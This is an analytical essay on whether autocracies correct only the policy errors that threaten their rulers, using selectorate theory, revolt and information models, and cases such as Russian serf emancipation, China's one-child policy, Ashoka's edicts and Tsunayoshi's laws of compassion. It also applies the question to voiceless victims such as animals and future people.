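# Whether autocracies correct only the errors that threaten the regime itself

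## What the claim says and how it could be tested

China's government broke up the country's collective farms around 1980, two decades after a famine under collective farming had killed tens of millions of people. In October 2015 it announced the end of the one-child policy, which had limited most urban couples and many rural ones to a single child since 1979. Both reversals show that a government nobody can vote out can still abandon a disastrous policy. They also suggest a limit, because the rulers themselves stood to gain each time. Collective farming had kept the country poor, and small families had left it with an ageing workforce. Such cases are the basis for the claim that autocracies correct an error only when it harms the rulers, and leave it in place when it harms only people without power.

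The claim faces two main objections. The first is that some rulers have ended wrongs out of conviction, when no revolt seemed likely. The second is that democracies also neglect beings that cannot vote or complain, which would make this a fault of governments in general. Neither objection can be judged fairly until "threatens the regime" is defined, because people use the phrase to mean very different things.

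### Terms

An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove the rulers through free and fair elections. This definition is consistent with the political scientist Adam Przeworski's description of democracy as a mechanism for processing conflict through elections, which he gives in the European Center for Populism Studies' interview *Professor Przeworski*. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, Przeworski (2022) points out that modern autocrats hold elections and win them, and that leaders who hold elections of any kind, even with no opposition, tend to stay in office longer than leaders who hold none. Autocracies can also be popular. Przeworski retracts his earlier statement that dictators are dictators because they cannot win elections, since some autocracies must have had wide support for at least part of their history. A ruler with wide support can presumably make more errors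 before any of them threatens the regime.

A correction means ending or reversing a policy or practice that does serious harm. Corrections come in degrees, and whether a change counts as one can depend on how the practice is described. When China moved to a two-child limit in 2015, Econlib (2015) relayed the demographer Nicholas Eberstadt's argument that the Communist Party had no plans to give up its authority over births and had "simply changed the ration". The government corrected the error if the error was the one-child limit, but not if it was the state's setting any limit at all.

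Repair, which may follow a correction, means admitting wrong, apologizing, paying compensation, or punishing the people responsible. A factory owner who stops dumping waste in a river has corrected the practice but has made no repair until the people downstream receive an apology or money.

It is also necessary to distinguish powerless victims from voiceless ones. The powerless can state their interests but cannot punish the rulers for ignoring them, for example prisoners or the members of a small and scattered minority. The voiceless cannot state or press their interests, and include animals, infants, future people and possibly some AI systems. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group concerned with the long-run effects of advanced AI, attributes much past progress against discrimination and cruelty to the wronged groups themselves, who argued, protested,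 went on strike and built movements. Chickens, of which people slaughter some 200 million a day, can do none of this. Digital minds (AI systems or simulated minds that might have experiences or interests that matter morally) might not do it either, since their makers could design them never to complain. A powerless group can sometimes gain power, for instance by refusing to deliver grain, but voiceless beings depend on others to take up their cause.

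### The claim and its converse

The claim is that every error an autocracy has corrected had harmed its rulers. This does not imply that autocracies correct every error that harms their rulers, so the claim could still be true if a government kept a policy that harmed its rulers for thirty years. Only a corrected error that had not harmed the rulers would refute the claim.

There is good reason to doubt that rulers correct all their damaging errors, because a ruler whose policy provokes protest can suppress the protest instead of ending the policy. According to Egorov and Sonin (2024), a dictator who was unable to repress the opposition and make elections uncompetitive would have to hand out resources or make concessions on policy. Authoritarian regimes instead build institutions for repression and for keeping the majority out of politics. However, Gerschewski notes in *Legitimacy in Autocracies*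 (2018) that repression is expensive in the long run and can itself set off protest.

The claim implies that autocracies do not correct errors that do no harm to their rulers. It therefore applies directly to people with no power or voice, whose suffering may not harm the rulers.

The claim covers every correction, so one clear exception would refute it. A defender may then fall back on "nearly every", which is more plausible but requires a count of cases, including small reforms that few outsiders heard about. The claim is also about why rulers correct errors, and they may have corrected an error that threatened the regime for some other reason. Przeworski grants that everything officials do has some effect on the regime's stability, but denies that survival is the motive for all of it. Autocracies also collect garbage, fill potholes and issue dog licences. If rulers end cruel policies that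 threaten the regime because those policies are cruel, we would expect them also to end cruel policies that pose little threat.

### Three readings of "threatens the regime"

On the narrowest reading, an error threatens the regime when it creates a survival threat, a risk that a revolt, a coup or a foreign power overthrows the ruler or the regime. This is the boldest version of the claim because it rules out the most. A single reform made in calm times only to save money would refute it. This version also implies that ordinary people have little leverage. Przeworski reports that only about one in eight breakdowns of authoritarian regimes results from mass protest. Protest from below and division at the top do reinforce each other, since a frightened elite splits over how to respond and a visible split encourages more protest. Still, rulers who cared only about survival would attend first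 to the ruling coalition, the people whose support they need to stay in power. Everyone else's misery would matter to them mainly where it might divide that coalition.

There is evidence against this bold version. In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Provide Public Goods*, Duckett and Wang found that the threat of rebellion alone could not explain the Chinese policies that extended public goods to rural residents in the 2000s. Officials, researchers and international organisations had developed ideas and policy options, which the central leadership adopted when they offered a solution to an external shock and served its goals for economic development. Providing a service is not quite the same as ending a harm, but if long neglect of the countryside counts as an error, the rulers began to correct it for reasons beyond fear of revolt.

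Those reasons fit a wider reading, on which any loss to the rulers can prompt a correction, whether of money, growth, prestige or security. This version still excludes reforms from which the rulers expected no benefit and which spared them no loss. It is a fair hypothesis as long as the loss can be identified before the correction and independently of it. However, slow losses may be mislabelled as threats to the regime's survival. National Review reported that people aged 15 to 59 fell from 70.1% of China's population in 2010 to 63.35% in 2020, and suggested that the regime's survival might depend on reversing such trends. That may be right, but a shrinking workforce also reduces growth over decades, which rulers would mind even if it did not threaten their hold on power. If every long-run economic problem counts as a threat to survival, evidence for the wider reading will be mistaken for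 evidence that autocracies correct only the errors that threaten the regime.

The widest reading counts any reason the rulers had as serving the regime, usually under the heading of legitimacy. No evidence could refute it. If an autocrat bans a cruel practice to which hardly anyone had objected, the ban can be explained as winning support if it is popular and as displaying the ruler's strength if it is not. Even a ban that nobody notices can be explained, because governments, as Gerschewski puts it, must also demonstrate to themselves that they are entitled to rule. A ruler's sincere conviction that the practice was wrong would then also count as serving the regime, and the rival view that some rulers act on conviction would be false by definition.

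Gerschewski defines legitimacy more exactly, as a relation in which the ruled regard the ruler's claim to rule as justified and obey out of a sense of obligation. Legitimacy in this sense is hard to observe. He reports critics' complaint that it becomes visible only when it is declining or gone, and adds that people in autocracies often give survey researchers the safe answer. Marquez (2015) goes further in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, arguing that explanations based on legitimacy conceal widely different and often inconsistent accounts of why people obey, and that social scientists would do better to describe those mechanisms directly.

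Gerschewski is more hopeful and points to indicators that researchers have used in democracies, such as tax compliance and voluntary military service. If someone can show that a policy was reducing tax compliance before the government dropped it, it seems reasonable to treat the lost legitimacy as a harm to the rulers like any other and to include the case under the wider reading. If the reform itself is the only evidence that legitimacy was at stake, the explanation is circular.

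### Four tests

The survival version and the cost version both make predictions, and four kinds of evidence can tell for or against them.

The most direct test compares two groups that a government has wronged in the same way, only one of which can cause trouble. The claim predicts relief for that group and little or none for the other. Equal relief would be strong evidence against it. The more the groups differ in other ways, the weaker the test. White, in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context*, describes how, from 1984, the government let rural couples whose first child was a girl have a second after a wait of three to five years. Rural families had resisted the policy, so the concession looks like a reward for resistance. But rural and urban families also differed in other ways, such as how much they depended on a son's labour, and the government might have treated them differently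 for that reason alone.

Timing is another source of evidence. If the rulers knew of the harm for years and acted only when the policy began to threaten them, the threat probably moved them. If they acted soon after learning of the harm, while the policy still posed little threat to them, that is evidence against the claim. Often the harm and the threat appear in the same years, and timing cannot then separate them. White, for example, lists widespread reports of female infanticide alongside rural resistance and conflict within the central leadership as causes of the change in 1984. The test also depends on what the rulers knew. During the famine local officials inflated their harvest figures, so some of the delay may reflect ignorance.

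Another test is whether the government repairs the harm a policy did. A ruler who ended a policy because it wronged people has a reason to say so and compensate them, while one who ended it because it was expensive has only a motive for silence, since an admission invites claims for money and embarrasses the officials involved. Free Malaysia Today's *The end of China's one-child policy, 10 years later* (2026), an opinion article, follows the career of Peng Peiyun, a senior family-planning official. In 1998 Peng became a vice-chairperson of the national legislature and head of the All-China Women's Federation, whose local cadres had helped to enforce the policy. Those promotions came while the policy was still in force, so they are weak evidence about repair. Peng's honorary presidency of the China Population Association is more relevant because it lasted until 2018, more than two years after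 the government had announced the policy's end.

A government that regrets an error may still keep quiet because it fears the consequences of confessing, so the absence of repair is only weak evidence for the claim. An apology is weak evidence against it, because a cynical government can apologise when doing so carries little risk. Stronger evidence against the claim would be repair that required a large sacrifice from the government and went to people who had no means of demanding it.

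The hardest test of the claim is whether autocracies correct errors whose victims, such as animals, cannot hurt the regime. The claim predicts that autocracies will leave such errors uncorrected. If an autocracy ended a cruel practice at some loss to itself, and no important group had pressed for the change, both the survival version and the cost version would be false. That conclusion would not follow if the ruler banned the practice to please animal lovers in the ruling coalition, or if the practice harmed the rulers in another way, as when crowded farms spread disease. If democracies also leave the practice in place, an autocracy's failure to end it is not evidence of anything specific to autocracy.

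### The option value argument

How rulers treat those who cannot hurt them also matters for the option value argument. It holds that preventing human extinction is good even if one doubts that the future will be good, because later generations will know more and can still decide what to do with it, whereas extinction would leave no such choice. Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, quotes William MacAskill's point that a surviving humanity can always let itself die out later or, more realistically, reduce its numbers. Rozendal points out that this works only if later people are both able and motivated to change course. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, describe what this would take when deciding whether to settle space: good enough values, good enough judgement about the consequences, and the will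 and coordination to act on moral reasons against strong economic incentives. The argument therefore assumes that whoever is in charge will notice and correct moral errors, including those whose victims cannot speak up. Critics reply, as in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, that this assumption fails in the worst futures. If the claim about autocracies is true, a lasting autocracy would be one such future, since its rulers might have the knowledge and power to end a wrong but no reason to do so.

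## The case that rulers correct only what costs them

Political economists usually explain an autocrat's policies as ways to stay in office. This approach gives the strongest support to the claim that autocrats correct only the errors that threaten their rule. Ending a harmful policy uses up money or the goodwill of people who profit from it. If a ruler uses either to help people who can neither remove nor defend him, he has less left to use on those who can.

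### The size of the ruling coalition

Autocrats usually have most reason to fear insiders. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite the political scientist Milan Svolik's estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) set out selectorate theory, which starts from these insiders, in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in who leads, which in a one-party state might mean the party's members. The leader draws the ruling coalition from this group.

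The leader controls a pool of resources, can spend it on public or private goods, and keeps whatever is left. Public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, benefit everyone in the country. Private goods, such as monopolies, bribes and jobs for relatives, go only to chosen supporters.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. A leader who needs 10 supporters can instead give each of them $100, which they prefer. A leader who needs 100 can give each only $10, so they would rather have the public good. Supporters prefer the public good once there are more than 50 of them, because each gift is then worth less than $20. The size of the population doesn't affect the choice, so a leader who needs only 10 supporters hands out gifts even if a hundred million people would each have gained $20 from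 the public good.

Ending a policy that harms everyone is a public good in this sense, so the theory predicts that rulers with large coalitions will do it more readily. Rulers with small coalitions may even benefit from the harm. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take an example from the political scientist Robert Bates. Many African governments made a state board the only legal buyer of crops. The board usually paid less than the world price, and the governments kept up production with cheap loans, fertiliser and seed. A higher price would have helped every farmer, but the governments could reserve the subsidies for farmers who supported them.

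A rival who promises better policies may still fail to win over members of the ruler's coalition, because they cannot be sure the rival will keep them on. In the model, a defector's chance of a lasting place in the rival's coalition is W/S, where W is the size of the coalition and S the size of the selectorate. If the ruler depends on 1,000 people out of a million party members, that chance is one in a thousand. Insiders therefore stay loyal to a ruler who gives them fairly little, and bad policy can last a long time.

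Broad comparisons are consistent with this argument. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, report that people in democracies live about 14 years longer than people in despotic societies, and that democratic leaders keep their jobs about half as long as autocrats. But democracies and autocracies differ in many ways besides coalition size, so Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues (2005), in *The Logic of Political Survival*, tried to isolate the effect of coalition size with cross-national statistics. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, find the argument appealing but object that the statistical technique produces omitted variable bias, which means it leaves out a factor that matters and credits that factor's influence to something else.

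### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that ending a harmful practice would cost the ruling coalition 100 in total, split equally among its W members, and that each member would gain b. The members agree only if their combined gain, W × b, exceeds 100. If b is 0.01, perhaps because the practice slightly pollutes everyone's water, the coalition needs more than 10,000 members before it agrees. A coalition of 1,000 would gain 10 in all and refuse, while one of 1,000,000 would gain 10,000 and agree.

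If all the victims are outside the coalition and their suffering does its members no harm, then b = 0. W × b is then 0 for a coalition of any size, so even a coalition of every adult citizen would refuse. In selectorate theory, large coalitions do better because the people who decide are among those who suffer. That reason doesn't apply when the victims are animals or prisoners from a despised minority.

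Only the members' concern for others can then lead to a correction. If each member would give up c to see the victims relieved, the correction goes ahead when W × c exceeds 100. Each member must be willing to give up more than 0.1 in a coalition of 1,000, but only more than 0.0001 in a coalition of 1,000,000. A large coalition has an advantage here too, provided that its members care a little and the total cost stays the same as the coalition grows. Closing a prison mine, for example, might cost the treasury a fixed sum. Banning a cruel way of raising animals could instead make food more expensive for every member. If each loses 0.05, each must be willing to give up more than 0.05, whatever the coalition's size.

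### When insiders remove a bad ruler

Coalition members who would gain from a correction may still be afraid to insist on it. In *Making Autocracy Work*, Besley and Kudamatsu (2007) find that autocracies include more very good and more very bad economic performers than democracies do, and try to explain why some autocracies govern well. In their model, one of two groups of citizens holds power. The ruler divides revenue between the groups and chooses a policy that affects everyone alike, where the wrong choice may bring the ruler a private gain such as a bribe. Insiders from the ruling group can remove a ruler who chooses the wrong policy, but doing so opens a contest for power that the other group might win.

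The insiders weigh the chance of a better ruler against the risk of losing power. Suppose, again for illustration, that the right policy is worth 20 to each insider, that one possible successor in five would choose it, and that each insider would lose 50 if they lost power. Removing the ruler brings an expected gain of 4, which outweighs the expected loss only if the chance of losing power is below 8 per cent. Insiders who think the risk is higher will tolerate a bad ruler, who then has no reason to behave well. The ruler may also bribe insiders to overlook bad policy, which is cheaper when there are few of them. Besley and Kudamatsu's evidence fits the model. Leaders changed more often in autocracies that had done well on measures such as growth, health and schooling than in those that had not.

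Secure insiders can thus force a correction without any threat of revolt, but they do it for their own sake. Every ruler in the model gives the ruling group as large a share of the revenue as the checks on his power allow, and no insider would want to remove him for that. The excluded group benefits only from policies that affect both groups alike.

### Concession, repression and revolt

People outside the coalition can threaten to revolt, which makes ignoring them risky for rulers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed an influential model of how elites respond to such threats. *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, 2015) describes the reasoning this model shares with many others: an excluded group can impose heavy losses through unrest, reform makes unrest less likely, and the alternative, repression, is also expensive.

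Suppose a revolt has a one-in-five chance of occurring and would cost the elite 1,000, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 200. If repression would remove the danger for 150, the elite will concede only if conceding costs less. The excluded group must also believe that the concession will last, since the elite could withdraw it once the danger had passed. As Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the rich may therefore have to democratise to bind themselves to their promises. If the victims cannot revolt, doing nothing has an expected cost of zero, so a self-interested elite would spend nothing to help them.

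Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that this account gives the elite no way to buy off some of the poor, and that it treats revolutionaries as an outside shock when they too make strategic choices. In their model, some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, make people better off but also help them to organise. A threatened ruler can provide more of these goods to give people less reason to revolt, or fewer to make it harder for them to do so. In one numerical example, rulers with coalitions of fewer than 39 people face no credible revolt because the population cannot organise, and rulers with coalitions of more than 662 face none because people are fairly content. Between those sizes, rulers with coalitions below 494 cut public goods and the rest expand them.

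A threat of revolt can make a harmful policy worse if the ruler has oil revenue or foreign aid. That income does not depend on a healthy and informed workforce, so the ruler loses less by cutting public goods. In statistical tests, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments with such income tended to respond to revolutionary pressure by reducing public goods and becoming more authoritarian, while governments without it expanded public goods and democratised.

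### The end of Russian serfdom

The emancipation of the Russian serfs in 1861 is a good test of the revolt argument, because the ruler himself gave fear of revolt as a reason. The law tied serfs to the land they lived on. They owed labour or payments to its noble owner, who could flog them, exile them to Siberia or sell them. In 1861 serfs made up slightly more than half of Russia's peasants. Most of the others were state peasants, who lived on government land and had more freedom.

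The timing of emancipation supports the claim. Serfdom was originally justified on the grounds that serfs supported the nobles while the nobles served the tsar. The nobles' duty to serve ended in 1762, which, as Finkel and colleagues note, removed much of the moral case for serfdom. Serfdom lasted another 99 years. Tsar Nicholas I (reigned 1825–1855) was uneasy about it. Russia's Presidential Library quotes him telling nobles from Smolensk that he could explain "how a person became a thing" only by cunning and deceit on one side and ignorance on the other. Yet he did not free the serfs of Russia proper. He had reason to be wary of the nobles, since conspirators had murdered his father, Paul I, in 1801, partly because nobles resented a decree that guaranteed serfs a minimum of land.

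Russia's defeat in the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856 exposed the country's backwardness, and conscription and false rumours of freedom set off unrest among the peasants. In March 1856 the new tsar, Alexander II, spoke to representatives of the Moscow nobility. Knight (2015) quotes him denying rumours that he wished to free the peasants, but adding that hostility between peasants and landowners persisted and that emancipation would have to come sooner or later. He said it would be much better for it to come "from above than from below". His listeners owned serfs, so he may have chosen fear as the argument most likely to persuade them. Finkel and colleagues offer better evidence of his motive, reporting that his personal reactions to reports from his secret committee on the peasants also show that he feared a spontaneous revolution.

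By 1861 Alexander was speaking of justice. In his emancipation manifesto, which The Spectator printed in English that March, he called improving the peasants' condition a mission from Divine Providence and said that the nobility acted "solely upon its respect for the dignity of man". An eyewitness, in a memoir excerpted in Macmillan's *Ending Serfdom in Russia*, remembers him telling army officers that "an end has been put to centuries of injustice".

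The terms of the reform were less generous to the victims than this language suggests. Serfs received their personal freedom, but most could own the land they farmed only if the landowner agreed to sell and they made payments to the state over 49 years. The manifesto assured landowners that they would not lose their legal rights without "a fit and sufficient indemnity". The compensation therefore went to the owners, at the former serfs' expense. We would expect this if rulers correct only the errors that hurt them, but it does not prove that Alexander lacked conviction. He could hardly have carried out the reform against the whole nobility, and he did reject proposals to free the serfs without land.

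A comparison with the state peasants suggests that fear of revolt was not the whole explanation. The government improved their legal and economic position from 1837 to 1841, two decades before it freed the serfs, although they do not seem to have been the more dangerous group. Finkel and colleagues count roughly eleven times as many disturbances among landowners' peasants as among other peasants from 1851 to 1871. The earlier reform may have helped to keep the state peasants quiet. Still, the order of the reforms makes sense if the government cared most about what the ruling coalition would lose, since helping peasants on government land took no labour from the nobles.

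Peasants posed little danger to the state in Prussia and Austria–Hungary, and Finkel and colleagues attribute their emancipation there in substantial part to a wish to improve government finances. These reforms count against the claim that autocracies correct only errors that threaten the regime, but they fit the claim that rulers correct only what costs them.

If concessions prevent revolt, the emancipation of the serfs in 1861 should have calmed the Russian countryside. Finkel and colleagues tested this using records of 3,615 disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871, drawn from a chronicle that Soviet historians compiled from the archives. They compared the change in unrest among serfs with that among state and royal-estate peasants, whom the reform did not directly affect. A bad harvest or a change in record-keeping that affected both groups equally would therefore not distort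 the result.

In 1861 and 1862, refusals by former serfs, such as withholding labour or rejecting the terms of liberation, rose by 720 per cent from their level before emancipation. Other peasants showed no such rise. Thefts and violence by former serfs also increased, and the army used more than 80 regiments against the unrest. From 1863, refusals by former serfs fell to about a fifth below their level before emancipation, though disturbances were larger than before and more likely to bring in troops.

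The chronicle records 387 disturbances concerning liberation during those two years, 350 of which arose from dissatisfaction with its terms. The government had let landowners draft the charters that fixed how much land the peasants received and what they owed for it, and many landowners used them to keep the best land. Peasants had not signed about half of the 73,195 charters in force at the start of 1863. The government appointed nobles as arbitrators to prevent abuses, but landowners pressured them. Leo Tolstoy, who served as an arbitrator, wrote that landowners wanted to thrash him and take him to court.

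Alexander could have feared a revolt and misjudged how to prevent one, so the unrest does not count against the explanation of why he acted. But it does count against the assumption that concessions bring peace, especially since Finkel and colleagues chose Russia as a case where that assumption was likely to hold. *The Tocqueville Paradox*, by Finkel and Gehlbach, offers an explanation for why concessions can lead to unrest. Rulers often have to leave a reform to local people who stand to lose from it, and citizens judge the results against what the ruler promised. In the paper's model, when local people control most of the process, a more ambitious reform leads them to carry out more of it but also makes rebellion more likely. *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States*, also by Finkel and Gehlbach, points out that rural unrest also increased because of the abolition of feudalism in revolutionary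 France and because the Ottoman Empire ended tax farming, in which private collectors gathered taxes. A ruler who knew this history might hesitate to correct even an error that threatened him.

### What rulers do not hear

A ruler cannot weigh a harm that nobody reports. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma. As Putkaradze (2024) explains it in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, advisers flatter a ruler who can punish them, so the ruler may want the truth but have no way of getting it. Gilli and Li (2021), in *Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability*, add from Wintrobe's argument that the ruler expects to be misled and so distrusts what advisers report.

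Putkaradze turns this into a mathematical model. In it, v is the gap between the country's actual results and the ruler's plan, and e is the part of that gap that advisers conceal. The ruler sees only v − e and responds in proportion to it. If the harvest is 10 below plan (v = −10) and advisers hide 8 of the shortfall (e = −8), the ruler sees a shortfall of 2 and corrects only for that. An adviser who told the truth the next year would have to report a shortfall of 10 even if nothing had changed. It would look to the ruler as though the adviser had let the problem grow fivefold, so it is safer to keep lying.

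In the model, the ruler governs effectively for a few months to a year. The country then deteriorates over many years, while the ruler still thinks the government is doing a reasonable job. Putkaradze assumes in most of the analysis that deception never decreases, which builds in some of this decline, but also matches the model to data on Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940.

Fear can therefore keep a ruler from learning even about harms that will hurt him badly. Inflated harvest figures may have had this effect during China's famine. He is probably even less likely to hear about harm to powerless people, because the officials who caused it want to hide it and the people near him don't suffer if they fail to ask about it.

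The economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice helps explain why some victims are easier to ignore than others. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman observed that people dissatisfied with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain in the hope of improving it (voice). Both are signs that something is wrong, and both can hurt those in charge. A factory that loses its best workers has to replace them, and one whose workers protest may have to stop production.

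Russian serfs had almost no way to leave, because the law bound them to their landowner's estate. Emancipation changed this little, since former serfs who had taken on payments for land could not leave their village commune until they had paid off their full share of its debt. They could still protest. Before 1861 serfs sent formal complaints to officials and even to the tsar. After emancipation, reported complaints almost disappeared, while refusals and violence surged. A landowner or governor could ignore a petition more easily than unploughed fields.

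Voiceless beings have neither option. A calf can struggle or cry out, but only the people in the barn will notice, and they usually profit from keeping it there. People born a century from now cannot withhold their labour today. Even a ruler who protected every critic from punishment would not learn of harm to these victims unless someone else looked for it and reported it. Even the economist Amartya Sen's argument that elections and a free press prevent famines depends on hungry people being able to speak and vote, or on others doing so for them.

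People who know about a harm also need a reason to end it. In the worked example, a coalition whose members gain nothing from the correction and don't care about the victims will refuse it, however much they know about them. Better information can even make policy worse. In Gilli and Li's model, a bad ruler may choose good policies to pass for a good ruler. Once insiders know which kind of ruler they have, the pretence no longer works, so the bad ruler stops choosing good policies.

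### What the models assume about motives

These arguments reach similar conclusions partly because they start from similar assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that leaders want power above all and, once it is safe, as much revenue under their own control as possible. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, calls it a canonical assumption that leaders put survival first, and supports it with the example of the Mexican leader Plutarco Calles. Calles crippled the economy to secure his power and prepared for its recovery only when he was about to leave office voluntarily. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues defend the assumption more generally, arguing that leaders must hold office to achieve any other political aim, so even those with admirable aims have to think about survival first.

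This defence shows that the need to survive limits what leaders can do, but leaves open what they will choose within those limits. In selectorate theory, a leader with a small coalition and a large selectorate can survive while spending little on supporters, and so has a good deal left over. The model counts this surplus as the leader's personal benefit, but the leader could spend it on freeing prisoners or inspecting slaughterhouses with the same chance of staying in power. Under the theory, secure autocrats therefore have the most room to act on their convictions, which it does not predict. A ruler who often purges insiders has less room. In Zeilberger's model, supporters who are no surer of their places under the present ruler than under a rival will stay only if the ruler matches the rival's best possible offer.

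Supporters' own values receive similar treatment. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include a term for a supporter's affinity with a leader, which covers anything from friendship to shared ideology. It could include support for a leader who opposed a cruel practice. They then analyze the case where affinity is close to zero, to study the effect of institutions. Egorov and Sonin leave emotion, religion and culture out of their survey of research on autocracies, but say this does not mean they are unimportant.

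Some rulers in Besley and Kudamatsu's model have a "moral stance" and choose the right general policy even in the final period, when nobody can punish them for choosing the wrong one. Insiders have reason to remove a bad ruler because the next one might be good. But even good rulers give their own group the largest share of the revenue they can, so their conscience doesn't help the excluded group when its interests conflict with theirs.

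Models of this kind can show that self-interest is enough to explain why rulers neglect people who cannot hurt them, but not that rulers have no other motive, because the rulers' motives are among the models' assumptions. A case like Russian serfdom cannot show whether rulers act only from self-interest either, since by 1861 fear of revolt, the lessons of a lost war and any moral objection Alexander had to serfdom all favoured emancipation.

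## Corrections made when no revolt threatened

Alexander II freed the Russian serfs partly because he feared a revolt. Cases in which the victims could not harm the ruler are a better test of whether autocrats ever act from conviction. Some rulers have renounced conquest after winning a war, protected animals or forbidden parents to abandon infants. Others have abolished slavery where the slaves could not rebel. Judging each case requires knowing what the ruler changed, what reason he gave, what he stood to gain and how long the change lasted.

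Historians know these cases largely because they are unusual. The cases can show that an autocrat may correct a wrong when nothing forces him to, but not how often this happens.

### Ashoka's remorse

Ashoka ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the third century BCE. Around 261 BCE he conquered Kalinga, a kingdom on the east coast. He described the war in edicts inscribed on rocks and pillars across the empire, which Oregon State University's *The Edicts of Ashoka* reprints in English. He writes that 100,000 people were killed, 150,000 were deported and many times more died, and he declares his "profound sorrow and regret". He adds that even a thousandth of that number would have weighed on his mind. He had already defeated Kalinga, so he did not need to appease its army.

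Few conquerors have admitted so much, but Ashoka does not offer in the edict to return the captives or give up the province. History of Odisha's *The 13th Major Rock Edict of Asoka* notes that he left this edict out of his inscriptions in Kalinga, where he addressed the people with words of care and justice instead. Historians attribute the omission to a wish to avoid stirring up painful memories of the recent conquest. The victims were unlikely to read the confession, so it carried little risk and is weak evidence of conviction.

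Ashoka's treatment of animals is stronger evidence, since animals could not reward or punish him. He claims that his kitchens once killed hundreds of thousands of animals a day. By the time of the edict they killed only two peacocks a day and sometimes a deer, and he promised to end even this. Twenty-six years after his coronation he banned the killing of a long list of animals, including parrots, tortoises, squirrels and rhinoceroses. He also forbade people to castrate cocks, burn forests without reason, or kill or sell fish on 56 days of the year.

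His subjects probably gave up little under these rules. Among four-footed animals, the general ban covered only those that were "not useful or edible". The rules protected goats, sheep and pigs only when they were pregnant, nursing or less than six months old. Ashoka still allowed most killing for food, as one would expect of a ruler who cared about animals but did not want to place a heavy burden on people.

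The edicts also had political uses. Ashoka governed people of many faiths, some of whom he had recently conquered, and he presented *dharma*, or moral principle, as a code that all of them could share. He appointed officers to spread it among every sect. He urged the forest peoples to adopt it too, and reminded them that he could still have them executed. A shared moral code and officials to teach it would have been useful even to an emperor who did not care about animals.

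Another reason Ashoka gives is that he ultimately valued only the consequences of actions in the next world. One could call this self-interest, but for many religious people the belief that cruelty is wrong is hard to separate from the belief that it brings punishment after death. If punishment in the next life counted as a loss to the ruler, no pious ruler's reform could be evidence against the claim, so it seems fairer to count only losses that an outsider could observe.

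How far people obeyed the edicts is unknown. Ashoka claimed that abstention from killing animals had increased beyond anything seen for many hundreds of years, but he was judging his own policy. There is also no good evidence of how long the protections lasted after his death in 232 BCE. His dynasty fell about half a century later. He tried to bind his successors only by persuasion, writing that he had inscribed the Kalinga edict so that his sons and great-grandsons would not think new conquests worth achieving.

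### Tsunayoshi's laws of compassion

The record is much fuller for Tokugawa Tsunayoshi, shogun (hereditary military ruler) of Japan from 1680 to 1709. He issued more than a hundred decrees later known as the laws of compassion. In *The Dog Shogun*, Bodart-Bailey (2006) traces them to the first weeks of his rule, when he banned slitting horses' sinews to make their gait livelier. He later had innkeepers look after sick travellers, whom they had often turned out to die on the road. He gave prisoners better ventilation, five baths a month and an extra garment in winter.

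In 1687 Tsunayoshi ordered communities to care for abandoned children and find them foster families. Three years later he made employers and local officials responsible for children whose parents could not raise them. Within a month he also required pregnant women and children under seven to be registered. He aimed to prevent infanticide, which was common. Many people believed that young children had no soul, and spoke of killing a newborn as sending it back. Infants could not ask for these laws, and few of the people who governed Japan seem to have wanted them.

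Tsunayoshi's laws on dogs made him notorious. In 1686 he forbade people to harm dogs, and he eventually punished offenders with death. By 1697 the government was keeping just over 40,000 strays in pounds at the edge of Edo, now Tokyo.

According to a satire that circulated after Tsunayoshi's death, a monk had told him that he lacked an heir because of killings in a previous life, and should cherish dogs because he was born in the Year of the Dog. If that were true, he would have protected dogs for his own benefit. But Bodart-Bailey points out that the monk's detailed diary never mentions the laws. Tsunayoshi said in his decrees that he wanted people to become compassionate. Bodart-Bailey attributes this aim to his reading of Confucian classics and to his mother, a greengrocer's daughter who had seen how samurai, the warrior class, treated commoners. His mother's influence is plausible, but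 Bodart-Bailey infers it from her background and closeness to her son.

Dogs were also a practical problem. Samurai mansions in Edo kept several hundred at a time and released unwanted ones into the streets, where packs of strays attacked commoners and killed children. People who fought back left dead dogs to rot in the city. Tsunayoshi first ordered people to feed the strays so the dogs would stop attacking, and later built the pounds. But the strays mainly endangered poor commoners, whom earlier shoguns had left to cope by themselves.

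Tsunayoshi may have worried about revolt in general. Refugee scholars from China taught that cruelty to peasants had brought down the Ming dynasty, which could have persuaded him to treat farmers well but would not have given him a reason to protect newborns or horses. No revolt seems to have been imminent, and EBSCO's *Tokugawa Tsunayoshi* notes that his moral legislation was unpopular but did not incite rebellion.

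Bodart-Bailey's own account suggests a more serious alternative to conviction as Tsunayoshi's motive, namely that the laws helped him gain power over the samurai elite. When he ordered people to register their dogs, his senior councillors let owners present any stray in place of a missing dog. He publicly blamed the councillors and temporarily suspended them. He also promoted men of low rank who depended entirely on him. Bodart-Bailey compares this with the sociologist Max Weber's description of rulers who win over the masses in order to weaken privileged groups.

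The laws could have served this purpose, but they were risky because they angered the lords and officials he relied on to govern, the people selectorate theory would expect him to please. He could have humbled his councillors over taxes or appointments without making himself ridiculous. I think the power struggle was at least as much a result of the laws as a motive for them.

### How far people obeyed the shogun

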